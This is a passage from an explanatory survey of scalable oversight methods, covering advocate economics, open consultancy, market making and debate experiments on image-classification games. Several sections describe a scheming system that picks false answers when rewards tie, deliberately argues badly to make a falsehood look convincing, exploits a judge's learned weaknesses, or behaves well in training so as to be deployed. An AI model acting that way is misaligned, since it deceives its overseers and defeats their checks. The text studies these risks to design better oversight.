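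A judge who has met many human salespeople can apply this standard to them, but it is harder to apply to a system more capable than the judge. A judge who underestimates how well the system can argue for a falsehood will mistake an ordinary case for a strong one. The judge also has to trust that the individual statements are true, as both of Yudkowsky's essays assume.

A second arguer makes the judge's task easier. Yudkowsky says that a judge who hears one arguer for each of two boxes is almost as well off as a judge who hears one curious inquirer, because somebody has a motive to present each sign. But many real questions have more than two sides.

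### When interested parties reveal what they know

Economists have modeled the same problem formally. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties may withhold evidence but cannot falsify it.

A judge can sometimes learn the truth from one biased advocate by assuming the worst about anything missing. Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a product from 1 to 5, which the seller can hide but not forge. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate has the average grade of 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will show theirs. Buyers then realise that hidden grades run from 1 to 3 and average 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs too. Soon only sellers with a 1 have a reason to hide the certificate. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

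This requires a judge who knows what the advocate could have shown and which decision the advocate wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can partly or wholly replace such knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the judge is about to make a mistake, one of the parties will then have the evidence to correct it and a reason to present it. But competition is not generally enough for a naive judge. For instance, two firms bidding for a contract might both keep quiet about a defect that their products share. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters' interests are directly opposed, but two copies of the same model may share a gap in their knowledge that neither can point out.

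Later work narrows the result further. Vaccari (2023) notes that it depends on the parties being well informed and effectively deterred from lying. An AI system can invent a quotation as easily as it can copy one, so it is deterred only if the judge can check what it presents and penalise falsehoods. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines the case in which disclosing evidence takes effort or money. Each party may then reveal less because others are revealing more, and adding a party can leave the judge worse off.

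### Why paying for one side can produce more evidence

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider evidence that somebody has to find. They argue that a decision maker may learn more by hiring one advocate for each side than by hiring one impartial investigator.

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) works through an early version of the model. A government can favour nuclear power, favour coal, or leave its policy unchanged. Looking for evidence in favour of one option costs the investigator an amount K and succeeds with probability x. The government favours an option if it has evidence only for that option. If it has evidence for both or neither, it changes nothing. It can base the investigator's pay only on the decision, much as a lawyer's fee may depend on the verdict.

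Suppose x is 0.6 and the government pays one investigator whenever the policy changes. An investigator who looks only for evidence in favour of nuclear power earns the payment 60% of the time. If the investigator looks into coal as well, the policy changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second search lowers the investigator's chance of payment, so the investigator would skip it even if it took no effort. Paying for an unchanged policy doesn't solve the problem, because an investigator can get that result by doing nothing. Tirole shows that when x is above one half, no payment based on the decision will get a single investigator to look into both options.

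Now suppose the government hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision favours that advocate's option. An advocate who doesn't search cannot win. An advocate who searches wins if their own search succeeds and the other advocate's fails, which happens 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. A payment of K/0.24, or about 4.2K, therefore covers the cost of searching on average. Both advocates search, so the government gets all the evidence there is to find.

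Unlike the advocates, the government has not written its bottom line in advance. Its decision depends on all the evidence, as the curious inquirer's estimate does. The advocates' fixed conclusions do not harm the decision in this model because the advocates argue for opposite conclusions and the government is bound to neither.

The argument assumes that pay depends only on the decision. If the government could pay for each piece of evidence, it could offer one investigator K/0.6, about 1.7K, for every successful search and would not need advocates. Training an AI system on a judge's verdicts resembles paying by decision, because the system is rewarded when the judge accepts its answer, regardless of the evidence it found. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that allows payment for information as well, still finds that people who care about the outcome are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

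Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) point out in *Sequential Advocacy* that the advocates in the 1999 model also cannot forge or hide evidence. Tirole considers what happens if they can hide it. If the nuclear advocate finds evidence for coal and hides it, and the coal advocate has found nothing, the government leaves its policy unchanged when it should favour coal. A single investigator who can hide evidence causes the opposite error. The investigator will look into both options if the payment is large enough, because two searches then give an 84% chance of finding something to use. But in the 36% of cases where both searches succeed, the investigator hides one result and gets the policy changed even though the evidence was balanced. Tirole also assumes that the government makes the best decision on the evidence it receives, and calls this a strong assumption.

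Beniers and colleagues add time to the model. If the nuclear advocate finds evidence early, the coal advocate can no longer win and can at best keep the policy unchanged. If the government pays advocates only for winning, the coal advocate will then stop searching. The government can instead pay advocates for preventing a loss, which costs more, or let one advocate search first and set the second one's pay after seeing the result, which takes longer. Debaters rewarded only for winning may have the same reason to stop trying once they are clearly behind.

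Neither model supports using a single advocate with an assigned answer before a trusting judge. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, one party is enough only if the judge is sceptical and well informed, and Dewatripont and Tirole's model requires an advocate on each side.

### Roger's case for letting the system choose

The advocate in these models does not pick its own side, but Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that an AI system usually should, even if it may be scheming (pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). During training, the system picks one of two answers and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge then assigns to that answer. After training, its choice is used as the final answer, without a judge. If the judge finds the best argument for the true answer more convincing than the best argument for the false one, a system that maximises its reward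 must choose the true answer, whatever it would prefer.

The argument relies on the truth being easier to argue for, which others who work on debate also expect. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) write that the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments, and that this is why people set up debates. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring this advantage by having a system argue for the true answer and for the false one, then comparing the rewards. The comparison works for any protocol and requires no assumption about which answer the system would pick.

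When the two answers are equally convincing, a hostile system can choose the wrong one every time, while random assignment still gives the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of asking an AI system.

### How much depends on motive

Suppose a system can make a convincing case for the true answer on 90% of questions and for the false answer on 60%, and that whether it can do one is independent of whether it can do the other. The judge accepts the answer argued for if the case is convincing, and otherwise picks the other answer. When the experimenter assigns the true answer, the judge is right 90% of the time. When the experimenter assigns the false answer, the judge is right only if the case fails to convince, which happens 40% of the time. If the experimenter assigns answers at random, the judge is right 65% of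 the time.

If the system chooses its answer to earn the most reward, there are four kinds of question:

| Which answer has a convincing case? | Share of questions | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | Either, for the same reward |
| Only the true one | 36% | The true one |
| Only the false one | 6% | The false one |
| Neither | 4% | Either, for the same reward |

The reward determines the choice on only 42% of the questions. On the other 58%, the system can pick either answer without changing its reward. A system that picks the true answer on all of these has a selection accuracy of 94%. One that picks the false answer on all of them has a selection accuracy of 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the judge stayed on after training and still rejected unconvincing cases, judge accuracy would be 90% with the first system and 40% with the second.

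A system that tosses a coin whenever the rewards are equal is right 65% of the time (36% plus half of 58%), the same as with random assignment. The two accuracies are equal whatever the two probabilities are, and whether or not they are independent. Letting the system choose its answer therefore adds nothing by itself in this example. Choice helps if the system prefers the truth when the rewards are equal and does harm if it prefers the falsehood, and training on the judge's verdicts does not push it toward either preference. A test with assigned answers would not reveal the preference, because the honest system and the hostile one would both score 65% if each argued as well as it could for whatever answer it received.

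Real judges give probabilities, so exact ties are rare. But if a judge would give 81% to the truth and 80% to the falsehood, lying lowers the system's reward by only one point.

Selection accuracy also depends on how well the system can predict the judge. Suppose the system knows the true answer but cannot tell in advance which cases will convince. If defending the truth wins 90% of the time and defending the falsehood wins 60%, its best strategy is always to defend the truth, which gives it a selection accuracy of 100%. If it then learns to predict the judge question by question, it can win whenever either case would convince, which is 96% of the time. This increases its reward but reduces its selection accuracy to 94% at best.

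Roger uses the same kind of ignorance to argue that open consultancy can beat debate. In one example, the truth is slightly more convincing on average, but individual arguments vary widely and unpredictably in how convincing they are. If the average gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, a judge who compares the two arguments picks the truth only about 56% of the time. A consultant who knows only the averages always does best by choosing the truth. In another example, the judge reads only Spanish and very few of the relevant quotations are in Spanish, so debate is barely better than guessing. A consultant who doesn't know about the judge's limitation still chooses the truth every time, in case the judge can recognise it on this question.

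Both examples assume that the system never learns the judge's weaknesses, but training on the judge's verdicts gives it the information it would need to find them. Roger expected the models of the time to be fairly bad at predicting when a false answer would be easier to defend.

### Reasoning before committing

Roger also describes a variant in which the consultant thinks out loud and commits to an answer only at the end. Suppose the only way to find out whether a mathematical statement is true is a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. A consultant with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result will contradict that answer. If the consultant may choose its answer afterwards, it does best by calculating first and then defending the result. The judge might even treat an opening that could lead to either answer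 as a sign of good faith.

This is the curious inquirer's method, but the system is still rewarded for convincing the judge and may only be rationalising an answer it had already settled on. The variant therefore works best when the judge can check the steps.

Open consultancy is also close to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers often score outputs with a *reward model* trained to imitate human ratings. Roger argues that, for questions that need a justification, giving an output a high score is close to judging it convincing. The two main differences are that reward models usually take account of more than convincingness, and that they may have learned the true answers to questions like those used in training. They lose the second advantage on questions that people cannot answer, which are the ones for which researchers want scalable oversight.

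A judge in open consultancy also has to ignore the system's choice of answer, even though that choice is good evidence if the system usually chooses well. A judge who relied on it would eventually accept every answer, which would leave the system nothing to learn from. Roger therefore recommends training the judge on randomly assigned answers, so that it learns to assess the argument as though the system had not chosen its side.

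### The replies

A researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments replied that in debate training, too, the reward for winning should shape which answer the system picks, and that the system can reason before it picks. The researcher concluded that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate. Roger accepted the first point but responded to the second that open-ended reasoning is a good way to find support for a true answer and may be a terrible way to find support for a false one, so a debater on the wrong side would still have to work backwards from its conclusion.

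The same researcher explained that the experiments assigned answers at random because a judge can score well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Starting from an even chance makes it easier to see how much a method of supervision adds. The researchers had not meant random assignment as a way of getting answers in practice. Roger agreed that it helps test whether debate works, but thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

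In another reply, someone who works on scalable oversight challenged the central condition, saying that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol in which the judge hears it. This person claimed to be able to write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and the debaters can attack each other's reasoning. The square root example corresponds to the 54% of questions in the example above on which both cases convince. A developer could have the system argue both sides before one judge without replies, a format that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls double consultancy. Comparing its results with those of debate shows how much the replies add.

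This reply concluded that where falsehoods are at least as convincing as truths, random assignment is better than choice, because a scheming system would take every opportunity to mislead. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate with very capable systems, largely because arguments often need an answer, but held that experiments should determine when this starts to matter. Roger had given a 70% chance that open consultancy, with training, would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on a set of reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues tested an open format in 2024.

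Roger also argued that developers should be able to identify the questions on which the judge's reaction is no evidence of the truth. One way would be to have the system argue each side to a separate judge and distrust the system's chosen answer whenever both judges are convinced. But a scheming system might argue badly on purpose when it has to defend the truth, which would make its preferred falsehood look like the only convincing answer. Roger lists this deliberate underperformance as a weakness that open consultancy shares with debate.

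## Market making: forecasting the judge's final view instead of defending an answer

Consultants and debaters argue for an answer that they choose or are given. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) instead proposes two models with no answer to defend. The *forecaster* predicts the judge's final belief, and the *arguer* is rewarded for moving that prediction as far as it can in either direction.

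### The procedure and the two loss functions

For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The forecaster gives a probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The arguer, which can consult the forecaster, writes the argument that it expects to move this probability furthest.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and gives a new probability.
4. They repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

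After training, the developers keep the forecaster and discard the arguer. A user who asks a new question gets the forecaster's prediction without any arguments. The judge has to give only one verdict per question during training, because the arguer's reward depends on the forecasts.

Each model has a *loss*, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Write pₜ for the forecast at step t and p* for the judge's final probability. The losses at each step are

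Forecaster: −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Arguer: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The forecaster's loss is smallest when its forecast equals the judge's final belief. The arguer's loss falls as the forecast moves further, up or down. Suppose the forecasts are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55, and the judge ends at 0.55. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Forecast | Forecaster's loss | Next movement | Arguer's loss |
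|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | Down 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | Up 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | None | 0 |

When the judge ends at 0.55, the lowest possible loss for a forecast is about 0.69, and the opening forecast of 0.70 has a loss about 0.05 higher. The forecaster's losses over the three steps total 2.16. They would have totaled 2.21 if it had kept forecasting 0.70, and 2.06 if it had forecast 0.55 from the start. Revising a poor forecast therefore leads to a lower total loss than keeping it, whereas a debater who changes its answer under the 2018 rules loses the debate. But the forecaster does best if its first forecast already accounts for the later arguments, and training should teach it to do this.

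The arguer pushed the forecast down and then back up, answering its own objection, which a consultant has no reason to do.

### What a stable forecast is supposed to mean

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.50 and a trader can change the event's probability. If the trader can raise it to 0.80, each dollar spent on "yes" shares returns $1.60 on average. If the trader can lower it to 0.20, each dollar spent on "no" shares returns the same. The trader therefore cares only about how far the probability moves, not which way. If traders have this power and the price still doesn't move, it presumably already accounts for everything they could do.

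Hubinger replaces the traders' actions with arguments. A stable forecast should then be what the judge would believe after hearing every argument the arguer could make, including those it never had to make. On open questions, Hubinger expects market making to cover more positions than debate, which shows the judge the best cases for only two. For these questions, the forecaster would give a probability to every answer the judge might write, and the arguer's reward would measure how badly the old probabilities predict the new ones.

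The arguer may lie, so Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate and lets the arguer question earlier copies of itself. Suppose a lie moves the forecast from 0.40 to 0.80. If the arguer then exposes the lie and the forecast falls back to 0.40, the arguer earns another 0.40. A forecaster that has seen this often enough should stop reacting to such lies, so lying would earn nothing. This works only for lies that questioning can expose.

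### Why the arguer must look only one step ahead

Katja Grace's earlier *How to buy a truth from a liar* suggested that a buyer pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, concluded that the scheme would fail because a liar who plans ahead would earn more by releasing the information in ever smaller fragments.

Under Hubinger's loss, splitting an argument into fragments that all move the forecast the same way scores nothing extra, since four movements of 0.10 add up to one of 0.40. But the arguer can gain by making the forecast swing back and forth. Suppose it has a proof that would move the forecast from 0.50 to 0.90 and settle the matter, and also a weak point on each side. If it presents the proof at once, it scores 0.40. If it first raises the forecast to 0.70 with one weak point, lowers it to 0.45 with the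 other, and then presents the proof, it scores 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.90, though the judge never sees the proof if the rounds run out first.

Hubinger therefore requires the arguer to be *myopic*, meaning it considers only its reward for the current step. A myopic arguer presents the proof immediately, because nothing else moves the forecast as far. Debate also needs a form of myopia, because a debater that cared about later debates might behave well in training so that developers deploy it, and then pursue other aims. But a debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate, and it is hard to tell whether its planning stops when the debate ends. In market making, an inspector would only have to detect whether the arguer plans beyond the current step. Hubinger thinks this is easier and counts it as the proposal's main safety advantage over debate.

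The forecaster must also be myopic, because its forecasts may influence what the judge ends up believing. Its lowest possible loss is 0.69 when the judge ends at 0.55 but only 0.20 when the judge ends at 0.95, so a forecaster that planned ahead could reduce its loss by steering the judge towards certainty. Hubinger wants it to predict as though its forecast had no effect on the judge.

To enforce this, Hubinger suggested having the judge estimate, with the forecaster's help, how likely each model is to be planning ahead, and penalising the models accordingly during training, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work.

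### Shah's objection and the larger claim

In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the scheme requires too much of the judge, who has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments presented, whereas a debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments. Shah concluded that market making can solve only problems in NP, while debate can solve problems in PSPACE.

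Shah's example is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. With 1,024 numbers, a debate can halve the list ten times and end at a single number. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe what the arguer says about the sum of half the list, so the arguer would have to build up the total through 1,023 additions.

Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the forecaster's answers to other questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

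- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the forecaster's answer is x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

If the forecaster gets a one-number list wrong, the arguer can change its forecast by stating the number. A forecaster that no argument can move must therefore be right about one-number lists. It must also be right about two-number lists, since the arguer could cite the correct answers for the two parts, and so on up to the full list. Its first forecast would be the correct total, so no long transcript would be needed.

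Hubinger changed the procedure to let the arguer ask the forecaster about anything, and claimed that the method then reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in finite time, however long. R is far larger than the class that debate with cross-examination reaches. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* puts ordinary market making at EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The result for R requires a judge who can use tamper-proof pointers to refer to texts too long to read. The proofs in that post give lower bounds, so the methods might reach larger classes than the ones it lists, but the proofs assume fully trained models.

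Shah doubted that training would get that far. The judge now trusts forecasts without being able to check them, and many of these are wrong early in training. The arguer can cite a wrong forecast, and the judge's verdict then trains the forecaster towards another error. Another commenter pointed out that the risk grows with the length of the chain. If a total depends on 100 forecasts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 37%.

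Two wrong forecasts can also support each other. The arguer could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the forecaster's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. Shah asks us to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can check that one is a rearrangement of the other but can't check the arithmetic.

The judge could prevent such circles by requiring every cited question to be simpler than the one it supports. For a list of numbers, "simpler" can mean "shorter". Another participant thought that correct answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones during training, because adding one more number to a shorter list's total is more convincing than a roundabout subtraction. The participant conceded that many other questions have no obvious simpler cases. Hubinger held that in theory the judge could enforce this requirement for any question a computer can settle. Shah compared this claim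 to saying that in theory a person could write down a perfect reward for an AI system.

Shah thinks debate handles short circular arguments better than market making does, because the whole line of argument is visible and an opponent can point out the circularity. Shah concedes that false forecasts might rarely survive in practice, since there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and a false answer would have to withstand all of them.

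### When the forecast never settles

Shah also described a case in which the arguer benefits from being unpredictable. The forecaster and the arguer can see many coins, and the arguer shows the judge one coin with each argument. The judge estimates the number of heads by counting the heads seen and adding half the number of unseen coins. This is reasonable if the arguer picks coins at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and time for ten arguments. The judge's estimate starts at 500, rises by 0.5 for each head shown and falls by 0.5 for each tail. If the arguer picks coins at random, the judge will see about six heads and four tails and end near 501, so the forecaster should open with 501. The best forecast then rises to 501.4 if the first coin is a head and falls to 500.4 if it is a tail. The forecast moves in every round, so the arguer earns something each time. If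 the arguer always showed the same coins, the forecaster would learn to predict the judge's final estimate from the start, and the arguer would earn nothing.

The final estimate is also about 99 below the true value. A cleverer judge could avoid this, but Shah thought it unreasonable to expect the judge to find the right strategy for every question.

Hubinger answered that such an arguer is not myopic in the intended sense. It gains from random choices only because its past habits shaped what the forecaster learned to expect, and a properly myopic arguer would treat the forecaster as fixed. Shah replied that ordinary training, even with a separate reward for each step, would still favour the habit of choosing randomly, because it earns more at every step. Hubinger agreed that separate rewards would not guarantee the right kind of myopia, and said training would need an extra constraint. The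 two did not resolve the point. Shah believed one could prove that debate training converges, because debate is zero-sum, but saw no similar proof for market making.

### Is a settled belief a true one?

A forecast that settles is still only a prediction of what the judge will believe. One commenter imagined an opening argument that persuades the judge to stop reading, so the forecast is stable because no later argument can change the judge's mind. The commenter added that debate has the same weakness. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they had heard every possible reply. Hubinger still tentatively thought that market making would probably end up closer to the truth than debate, because it isn't limited to two sides.

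Some questions also take too long to settle. Another commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still argue about today. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the forecaster learns to predict an opinion the judge is still forming. Hubinger intended to train only on questions where the forecast settles, but then the forecaster gets no training on the slow ones. He said its behaviour on those would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knew.

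An arguer may also mislead by omitting context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.1. A persuasive claim raises the judge's estimate to 0.4, but further context would lower it to 0.2. A seller whose pay depends on the claim's immediate effect makes the claim and omits the context. In Hubinger's procedure, an arguer would earn 0.20 for supplying the context in the next round, so the correction should come if there is another round.

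Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to decisions in general. Copies of a model take turns offering information to a judge who must choose an action. After hearing everything, the judge estimates how much each piece of information improved the choice and rewards the copies accordingly. The number of turns has no fixed limit, because a known group of copies could collude to raise their total reward.

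They prove that, in equilibrium, only the first copy speaks. It considers the pieces of information that no later copy can profitably answer and offers the one that looks most valuable to the judge. It has no answer to defend, but it has to choose an argument that holds up against every reply, much as a debater has to choose an answer under commitment.

Useful information may fail this test because it is too hard to defend. In another of their examples, a true piece of information would lead the judge to choose an action worth one unit more than the alternative. An easily produced reply would wrongly persuade the judge to ignore it. A rebuttal to that reply exists, but producing it would mean giving up 100 units. No copy will do that, so the first copy never offers the information and the judge takes the worse action. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022)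 also warns that both debate and market making sometimes reward misleading arguments.

### Experiments with language models

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a small working version of the method for a course on AI alignment. It showed that freely downloadable language models could play both roles, but it left out the training steps, and Holmes did not present it as a test of whether the method works.

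*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which the same model played both forecaster and arguer. One question was whether it was morally wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The forecaster gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The arguer then wrote one sentence to raise or lower that probability as far as possible, and was told not to make anything up. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the first and last forecasts.

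The experiments tested 16 models from three families on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge and ethics. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| Scruples: everyday dilemmas | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
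| CommonsenseQA 2.0: general knowledge | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS: common moral judgments | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS: justice | −0.31 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

For the GPT models on justice, the paper reports an average change in accuracy of −1.00, but its five individual results average −0.31. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. Gains varied widely between models. Llama 70B gained almost 17 points on common misconceptions, while the other three Llama models gained about one point on average. Among the Qwen models, the mid-sized ones tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues suggest that small models cannot make good use of the arguments and that large ones have less room to improve.

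The experiment differs from Hubinger's 2020 proposal in ways that limit what it can show. It had no separate judge, so the "forecaster" was giving its own answer and reconsidering it. Gho and colleagues also didn't train either model on the two losses. In the proposal, training should make the first forecast as good as the last, because users receive a forecast made without any arguments. Gho and colleagues measured the gap between the first and last forecasts, which successful training would close.

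The arguer also knew no more than the model it was trying to persuade, whereas scalable oversight concerns systems that know more than their judges. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and did not test deceptive arguers. They also did not test how the model did when it reconsidered without reading any arguments, so part of the gain may have come from answering the question several times. Their stopping rule was loose enough to count forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as settled, although the answer changes from no to yes.

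Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point. They do not describe the debate format they used, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a forecaster and an arguer train on Hubinger's losses with a separate judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides software for comparing any scalable oversight methods but demonstrates it only on debate. The 2026 paper on information markets includes a working server where people and AI systems can trade answers, but reports no training experiment.

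## Experiments with image-classification games

Commitment is simplest to test in a game where nobody can change what a claim means. In image-classification games, two programs see a picture that the judge cannot see, and they show the judge small pieces of it. The pieces are always genuine, so a dishonest program can mislead the judge only by choosing which pieces to show. In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran such a game both with and without commitment, so their experiment is the most direct test of the rule.

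### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network they had trained in advance to name a digit from a few pixels picked at random from the pen strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Two players saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the pen strokes to the judge, who saw four or six in total. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5, but Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would also fit a 6. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

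The players chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a game and spends more time on the promising ones. Each move used 10,000 trial continuations, and the search could check how the judge would score any set of pixels, so the results approximate perfect play against this particular judge. The players did not learn from experience. A trained debater would have to predict the judge's scores and might do worse.

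In the version with commitment, the liar named a digit before anyone revealed a pixel. At the end, the judge compared its scores for the two claimed digits and ignored the other eight. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In the version without commitment, the liar won if the judge gave its highest score to any wrong digit.

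| Pixels shown | Who moved first | Honest player won, no commitment | Honest player won, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment raised the honest player's win rate by 25.5 points with four pixels and by 14.5 points with six.

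### Why the comparison isolates commitment

Both versions used the same judge, images and number of pixels. In both, the liar needed a false digit to score higher than the true one at the end. With commitment, this had to be the digit the liar had named, but without commitment it could be any of the nine false digits. If the honest player revealed a pixel that ruled out a 9, for example, an uncommitted liar could switch to a 7. The gap between the two columns measures how much this freedom helped the liar, so it supports the order-of-choices argument in a real game.

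The search differed slightly between the versions. A liar who gets nine attempts will sometimes win one because the honest player's search went badly by chance. To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues ran three games for each lie and averaged the results. Without the averaging, the honest player won 83.8% of the time with four pixels and 87.7% with six, so the averaging accounts for very little of the gap.

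Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last. In the four-pixel game, moving second raised the honest player's win rate by about 17 percentage points without commitment and only about 3 with it. In the six-pixel game, the advantage fell from 14 points to 3. Part of the advantage may come from the limits of the search, because the second player has fewer moves to look ahead. In a later replication, moving second helped a lot when the search was shallow and much less when it was deep.

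A few lies still worked after the liar had committed to them. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies in the committed game were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was their rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink. An honest player could prove that a digit is not an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow this, and making a liar commit to a false claim helps only if the opponent can show the evidence against it.

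### What the digit game leaves open

The experimenters decided which player would be honest, so no system chose between honesty and lying. They also didn't test consultancy, so the results cannot show whether a single player who committed to a digit would have helped the judge just as much.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random pixels, so its predictions did not account for two opponents choosing them. They deliberately kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the players would have required the true digit as a label, and debate is meant for questions whose answers the trainers do not know.

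The digit game also has no language. In the 2019 trials with human experts, dishonest debaters kept their wording but changed what they meant by it. A debater can't do that with "This is a 6", so the game shows what commitment can do under very favourable conditions.

Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in words about which it is, in front of a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the debate. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's first lie forces him to tell others, and each one is a new claim that Alice can test against the picture. The team did not run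 a formal experiment, but the honest player tended to win when they played informally. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask questions, because inventing a detailed lie takes time.

### A larger game with 36 cells

*my personal research agenda version 1*, from April 2026, reused the digit game, added consultancy, and removed the instruction to be honest. Player A names whatever digit will earn the highest score from the judge and reveals parts of the image to support it. Player B reveals other parts to lower that score. B doesn't name a digit, because in the complexity argument one side proposes a solution and the other looks for flaws in it. A named the right digit about 95% of the time in debate and about 90% in consultancy.

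A follow-up in August 2026 extended this game to six sets of images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits, items of clothing, small colour photographs, and an altered version of each. The alteration gives every class the same average and the same simple correlations between pixels, so a judge has to recognise more complicated patterns.

The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge saw four. On the digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time with random cells and 99.2% of the time when a helper picked them. The helper chose the four cells that made the judge most confident in the answer of a second network, which saw the whole image. The helper was not told the correct answer. In the two-turn debate, A revealed two cells and then B revealed two. In the four-turn debate, they alternated one cell at a time. In consultancy, A revealed all four. This was open consultancy,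 because A also chose its own answer.

In every version of the follow-up, A committed before the judge saw anything, so the follow-up does not repeat the 2018 comparison. Its results concern what A's early commitment achieves with different judges, and when B should commit.

### A fixed judge and a strong consultant

In the first set of experiments, the judge had learned from random cells and did not change. A could search all 58,905 possible choices of cells, and B was a pure critic that named no answer. The table gives A's selection accuracy. The last column is for the case where A had no control over the cells and named the class that the judge would favour on average across all the choices.

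| Images | Open consultancy | Four-turn debate | No control over the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Photographs | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Photographs, altered | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

Debate beat open consultancy on every set, by 5 to 23 points. The consultant also committed to its answer early, but this did not stop it from misleading the judge. It had so many cells to choose from that it could often find four that made the judge confident in a wrong answer, and it committed to that answer. On the altered clothing images, it committed to a wrong answer about half the time.

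To see how this depended on the consultant's strength, the experimenters made it a *quantilizer*, a weakened player that ranks its options and picks at random from the top of the list. A strong quantilizer picks only from the very best options, and the weakest picks from the whole list. On all six sets, the consultant's selection accuracy fell as it got stronger, by 3 points on the ordinary digits and by as much as 23 on the altered ones. In debate, selection accuracy changed little.

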